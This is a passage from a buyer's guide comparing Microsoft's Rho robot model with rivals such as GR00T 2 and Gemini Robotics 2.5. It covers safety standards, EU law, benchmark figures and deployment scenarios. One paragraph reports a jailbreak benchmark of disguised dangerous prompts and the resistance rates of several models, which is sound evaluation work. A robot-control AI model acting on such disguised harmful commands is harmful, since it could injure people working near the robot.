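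This setup depends on Rho following the planner's commands. If Rho mostly reacts to the scene, a better planner won't help, which is why Bagaria and colleagues call testing Rho's response to language a crucial step. A team that finetunes Rho on a single task may also leave the planner with only one command that works.

A planner that checks the scene between steps can't stop a bad movement halfway through, so the robot still needs the limits, watchdogs and emergency stop. The planner can also introduce mistakes, for instance by misidentifying a full cup as empty.

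### Standards and law

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that build them into a working installation. Part 2 is usually the relevant one for someone deploying Rho. The new edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds cybersecurity, and includes earlier guidance on how hard a robot may press against or strike a person who shares its workspace.

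The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it applies to the whole installation. An installation can still be dangerous if its arm meets Part 1 but holds a knife. The practical way to use Rho under such a standard is to have safety-rated hardware handle functions such as speed limits and protective stops, so that they work whatever the model predicts. Buyers should check that their robot has these functions, especially if it was designed for research.

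In the European Union, the 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to the Regulation's corrected text. The Directive still covers machines that companies put on the market before then. The EU has also been revising its AI rules, so a company should check the current texts of both sets of rules before relying on a date or an exemption.

Most duties in the Regulation fall on the manufacturer, and a company that assembles a machine for its own use counts as one. A company that buys two arms, adds grippers and cameras, and runs Rho on them could easily qualify. The Regulation also requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space, so for such a machine workspace limits are a legal requirement as well as good laboratory practice. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety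 function, such as detecting people, an independent body has to assess it, which is another reason to keep Rho out of the safety system.

Updates can also create new duties. Under the Regulation, anyone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan, and so creates a hazard that requires new protective measures, can take on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected part or the whole machine. Fifteen corrections that help Rho seat a plug are unlikely to count as such a change, but finetuning the same robot to use scissors might.

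## Choosing between Microsoft's model and its rivals

Microsoft claimed only that Rho-alpha was its first robotics model derived from the Phi series, but some coverage made the company sound like a newcomer to robotics. TechPlugged's *Microsoft moves physical AI beyond the factory floor* called Rho-alpha the company's "first robotics foundation model". TechRadar used "first robotics model" in its headline, though its article kept the qualification about Phi.

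### Microsoft's earlier robot models

Microsoft researchers had worked on at least four other robot models before January 2026, some of them with universities:

- **PLEX** (2023) learned from robot recordings and from videos that contained no robot commands. One part predicted what the robot should see next, and another worked out the movements that would get it there.
- **TraceVLA** (2024), a joint project with the University of Maryland, drew the recent paths of moving things onto the camera image, so that the model had some record of what had just happened.
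- **Magma** (2025) could operate software as well as a robot arm. It had about 8 billion parameters and used a language model from Meta's Llama family.
- **TwinVLA** (2025), a joint project with Yonsei University, combined two copies of a one-armed model so that it needed less two-armed training data.

The press's phrase is therefore wrong by Microsoft's usage. The Magma paper's title calls the model "A Foundation Model for Multimodal AI Agents", and its developers tested it on robots almost a year before the Rho-alpha announcement.

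TraceVLA complicates even Microsoft's narrower claim. Its main version used OpenVLA, but the researchers also trained a smaller one from Phi-3-Vision, a Phi model. Andrey Kolobov, now Rho's project lead, was one of the researchers. Microsoft can still defend "first" if it counts only models that the company developed and presented as its own, which would exclude one version of a model in a joint academic paper.

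This history is mildly reassuring for a buyer. Kolobov also worked on PLEX and TwinVLA, and Reuben Tan of the Rho team was a lead developer of Magma. Bagaria and colleagues describe PLEX as a forerunner of today's video-based robot models. The Rho team expects to use such models in future versions of Rho.

### What Microsoft and its partners gain

Microsoft wants companies to train and adapt robot models in its cloud. It argues on its Azure site that programming robots for one task at a time is the main cost of developing them. A company that agrees could bring its recordings to Foundry, adapt a model there and come back whenever a job changes.

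Microsoft hasn't explained how it expects to make money from Rho, but it would probably do so by selling computing. Training, simulation and storage all use Azure, so a customer who keeps adapting a model keeps paying Microsoft. Giving away Rho's weights would fit that strategy, because engineers who learn to use Rho for free may later want a hosted version.

Anyone can run downloaded weights on another company's servers or on a computer beside the robot, which weakens the plan. The case for using Azure is stronger for training, which needs expensive processors for a limited time.

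Three other companies helped with Microsoft's robot models, and their interests differ.

**Nvidia** makes Isaac Sim, the software Microsoft used to simulate robots for both Rho-alpha and Rho, and the processors Microsoft used to train Rho. It also competes with Microsoft through its own GR00T models. Supplying a competitor is probably not a problem for Nvidia, because it sells processors whichever model a customer picks.

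**Teradyne Robotics** is the parent of Universal Robots. Bagaria and colleagues thank it for technical support on the UR AI Trainer and name it as a participant in the Research Early Access Program. So for at least one participant, the program involved working with Microsoft's researchers as well as trying out a model. Teradyne presumably hopes a good free model will sell more robot arms, but its help with experiments doesn't mean it has decided to put Rho in its products.

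Scale AI recorded the UR AI Trainer demonstrations and worked with Microsoft on how to collect them. Scale AI sells data, so it could offer similar recordings to Microsoft's rivals. If midtraining explains much of Rho's lead on that robot, another company may be able to match it easily.

### Six models without a common test

The table lists the main alternatives as of early December 2026. Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November, and Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 the next day. A dash marks something to ask the developer about. Model size is also worth asking about because it determines what computer the model needs. Rho has about 5.2 billion parameters.

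| Model | Training data | Robots | Access and licence | Best evidence from its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Google DeepMind) | – | Tabletop arms to full humanoids | Google's robotics partners | 96% success at sorting parts for Mercedes-Benz |
| GR00T 2 (Nvidia) | About 403,000 hours of video filmed by people as they work, 23,500 hours of teleoperation, 10,000 hours with hand-held grippers | Several, including YAM arms | Weights due in December; no licence by mid-November | 95% success on 50 tasks, with five demonstrations of each |
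| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Robot demonstrations, with mistakes labelled, and videos | – | Probably no public weights as of September | – |
| MolmoAct2 | Includes 720 hours on two-armed YAM robots | YAM, Franka, SO-100 and SO-101 arms | Free download; check the licence | 97.2% on LIBERO |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | More than 100,000 hours with hand-held grippers | – | – | – |
| Rho (Microsoft) | More than a dozen kinds of robot, then 260 to 289 physical hours on each of three | YAM Box, UR AI Trainer, FR3 Duo | Free download; check each licence | 80% success on five FR3 Duo tasks |

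The access entry for π0.7 is an inference. Bagaria and colleagues set out to compare Rho with the strongest models that have downloadable weights, and they used the older π0.5. They would have had little reason to choose it if π0.7's weights had been available.

GR00T 2's status was still changing in early December. On 18 November, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the weights would arrive in December and had no licence yet. On 1 December, Nvidia included GR00T 2 in an announcement of open models. Before planning around it, a buyer should check that the weights are online and that the licence allows the intended use.

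The percentages in the last column can't be ranked, because each comes from a different test. For example, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of trials, up from 0% for the earlier model. Rho succeeded at Microsoft's toolbox task in 46.7% of trials. But Google's robot only had to close the lid, which was one of four stages in Rho's task. A robot that completed each of the four stages 93% of the time would complete the whole task only about 75% of the time.

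Results for the same model vary between testers, as π0.5's very different scores on RoboEval showed. The best comparisons come from one team running several models on the same tasks. Microsoft tested Rho this way, but it used GR00T N1.7, so its results are little help in comparing Rho with GR00T 2.

### A small model adapted to each robot

Most robot owners have one or two kinds of arm and a limited list of jobs. Rho's approach takes advantage of this, because the model doesn't have to work on every robot straight away if the owner can teach it quickly and fix its mistakes. Owners can run everything on their own computers, and once they have downloaded the model, nobody can withdraw it or raise its price.

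This approach also takes little work by the standards of the field. One person working 40 hours a week could record 280 hours of demonstrations in seven weeks. That is too much for an owner with a handful of tasks, but it would make sense for a robot's manufacturer. If 50 customers each taught the robot five tasks, the total of 250 tasks would be enough to justify the recording time, by the same calculation that showed midtraining was not worthwhile for a single owner.

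The main objection to Rho is that it still needs about 100 to 300 demonstrations of a difficult task, and even then it often fails at the hardest ones. A model first trained on much broader data might need far fewer demonstrations.

### Enough data to skip the adaptation

Xiaomi and Nvidia are betting on that broader experience. Both collect most of their data without robots. Xiaomi uses hand-held grippers, and Nvidia uses mostly first-person video of people working. Recording 403,000 hours would take about 200 people a full working year, but the developer only has to do it once, and every user of the model benefits.

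The best argument for this strategy is that more data measurably helps. In a controlled experiment described in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), Nvidia increased the amount of human video, and average progress on 72 tasks with physical robots rose from 50% to 70%. GR00T 2 can learn from ordinary video because it is a world-action model, which predicts future images as well as movements. In one test, it learned from human demonstrations alone to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, and succeeded 65% of the time.

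GR00T 2 still isn't ready to work without adaptation. In *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Docca (2026) writes that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks "at least once" without any demonstrations of them. 易 gives the average success rate across the tasks as 40%. The two figures are compatible. If the model never completed ten of the tasks, it succeeded about half the time on the other 40.

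Average success rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes to record. This is a serious challenge to Rho, whose reduction from 300 demonstrations to 150 is much less attractive if another model needs five.

However, Nvidia chose the tasks and ran the tests, and the tasks may have left more room for error than stacking tumblers or plugging in an adapter. 易 also points out that GR00T 2 still needs some general movement data from the target robot to adjust to its body, which is close to the purpose of Rho's midtraining. The two strategies may become similar, with a lot of general data first, then some data from the robot, then a handful of demonstrations. It is still unclear how much of each a difficult task requires.

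### A closed model with a laboratory behind it

A company can also partner with a leading laboratory that develops the model. The laboratory keeps improving the model, and its engineers have a reason to help when an important partner runs into trouble. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's model as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety.

The best evidence for this strategy comes from a trial on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Google DeepMind ran it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job. The robot succeeded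 96% of the time.

This is more impressive than a laboratory demonstration, since conditions in a factory are harder to arrange to suit the robot. But Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the robot's speed. If the figure came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. If it came from 2,400 in 2,500, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

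The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is one bracket and a container holds ten, only about two containers in three would come out right. If an attempt is a whole container, the robot is much more reliable, because 96% of containers would come out right.

Google's other results are harder to interpret. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the kind of task. A 30% relative improvement could mean going from 10% to 13% or from 70% to 91%. The individual results that 智东西 lists include a rise from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, though the robot still failed at sweeping almost half the time.

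A leading laboratory can also put more work into resisting harmful requests. Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside the model, a set of several hundred dangerous prompts disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. As 凤凰网 notes, the 99.5% score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, so a company gets that protection only if Argon, or an equally resistant model, screens the commands first.

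The drawback is that an outside company depends on Google. It can't inspect the weights, and Google decides who becomes a partner. Google can also change the terms or work just as closely with a competitor.

### A general language model at the controls

The most radical option is to use a general model, such as GPT-6 Astra, instead of a robot model. A general model has broad knowledge of objects and can interpret unusual requests, and it improves with each release without any work by the robot's owner. Jim Fan, who leads Nvidia's robotics research, joked at the launch of GR00T 2 that this meant winter was coming for people like him.

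Early scores are promising. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120, and that Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 64.9% on two-armed tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark.

Speed is the biggest obstacle. In the RoboLab test, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per response. A YAM Box would go through about 557 commands in that time, so it would have to stand still or carry out a very long plan based on old images. The fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds per prediction, roughly 150 times less. Waiting is acceptable when a robot is tidying a shelf, but not when it has to react to a cup that has started to tip over.

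To avoid the delay, the language model can write a program that controls the robot at full speed. Docca says this approach, called agentic robotics, is growing, and that people can read the resulting code. The language model can also direct a faster robot model. 易 describes a demonstration in which a reasoning model planned and checked the work while GR00T 2 moved the robot and recovered from errors. The robot assembled three kinds of toy and succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each.

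That last result suggests that dividing the work between the two kinds of model is better than using either alone. It also strengthens the case for Rho, which could take GR00T 2's place in such a system if it follows short commands reliably, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

### A university lab with YAM arms

A research lab needs a model that it can inspect and change, and that others can use to repeat its work. This rules out Gemini Robotics 2.5 for most purposes and leaves Rho, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and, if Nvidia releases the weights as planned, GR00T 2.

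Rho-YAM-Box is a sensible first choice if the lab owns a YAM Box or can copy Microsoft's camera positions and arm spacing. It comes with code for finetuning and corrections. If the lab has mounted its YAM arms differently, MolmoAct2 is equally worth trying, because its developers also trained it on a two-armed YAM setup, which may be closer to the lab's own.

Suppose the lab wants the robot to load test tubes into a centrifuge. It could record 150 demonstrations, finetune Rho and one rival on them, and run 30 trials of each from the same starting positions. At 30 seconds per demonstration and two minutes per trial, including resets, this would take a little over three hours with the robot. If Rho succeeds 24 times and the rival 18 times, the lab should prefer Rho only slightly, since two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

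The lab should try GR00T 2 as soon as it can, starting with five of the same demonstrations. There is already some evidence that it works on these arms. Docca mentions that a company, MicroAGI, trained it further by trial and error and uses it to swap Ethernet cables with a YAM arm. In Nvidia's tests, a YAM robot assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after learning only from people using hand-held grippers. The lab should save its original images, joint angles and gripper positions so it can convert the recordings for whichever model it uses next year.

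### A factory with UR arms

A factory should first ask whether it needs a learned model. If parts always arrive in the same place, ordinary programming is faster and more predictable. If the robot will only ever do one precise job, with small variations, a small network trained for that job may be better than any of the models in the table. Rho is worth considering when products change often and someone would otherwise have to reprogram the robot each time.

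Reliability then decides whether the robot saves any work. Suppose a worker needs one minute to pack a toolbox by hand and two minutes to sort out a failed attempt by the robot. This is how much of the worker's time 100 toolboxes would take:

| Robot's success rate | Failures | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | – | 100 minutes |
| 46.7% | About 53 | 107 minutes |
| 80% | 20 | 40 minutes |
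| 96% | 4 | 8 minutes |

At the success rate Rho reached in Microsoft's toolbox test, the factory would be better off without the robot. At 80%, the robot would save an hour, but someone would still have to stay nearby. That rate may be realistic, because Murray and colleagues reached it on a toolbox task with a few corrections.

The factory could therefore start a pilot with Rho-UR-AI-Trainer on one job where a failure does no damage. It would record about 150 demonstrations, correct the robot where it fails most and then run 300 trials. If 285 succeeded, the true success rate would probably be about 92% to 97%, which is precise enough to calculate the savings. If the job involves plugging things in, the factory should also apply for early access to Rho-alpha, because its touch sensing might help.

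GR00T 2 is the obvious model to test alongside Rho. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing and that Siemens is evaluating it for industrial use, but gives no success rate for either. With either model, the factory should ask Universal Robots what it will support. A slightly less capable model may be the better purchase if it comes with prompt help when the production line stops.

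### A humanoid maker

Rho is a poor fit for a company that builds humanoids. It can represent each movement with at most 32 numbers. The positions and orientations of two wrists take up 18, which leaves seven for each hand and none for the waist, neck or legs. Many humanoid hands have more than seven joints to control. The company could enlarge the network, since the code is public, but Rho's pretraining would not have covered balance or walking. Rho could still be useful for controlling the arms of a stationary humanoid with simple grippers.

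Google offers the most complete system. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a model that controls a whole humanoid "from feet to fingertips" and keeps its centre of gravity balanced. A humanoid maker could also show customers the Mercedes-Benz trial. But if the maker used Google's model, much of the product's value would belong to Google, which can supply the same abilities to rival makers.

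Nvidia is the better choice for a company that can't become a Google partner or wants to keep control of its software. In October 2026, it announced a reference design for a humanoid, along with datasets and software to run the robot, at a conference in Berlin. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) says the aim is to draw more industrial robot makers into a single set of Nvidia tools. Relying on those tools is also a form of dependence, but a company that has the model weights can keep using and changing them if its relationship with Nvidia goes wrong.

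A small humanoid maker could start with GR00T 2 for movement and a general language model for planning, then focus its own work on what neither provides. 易 argues that startups can still compete on precise handling, touch and real-time response, even under pressure from both Nvidia and the general-purpose laboratories. The maker should keep the planner easy to replace, because general models improve every few months and a humanoid has to last for years.
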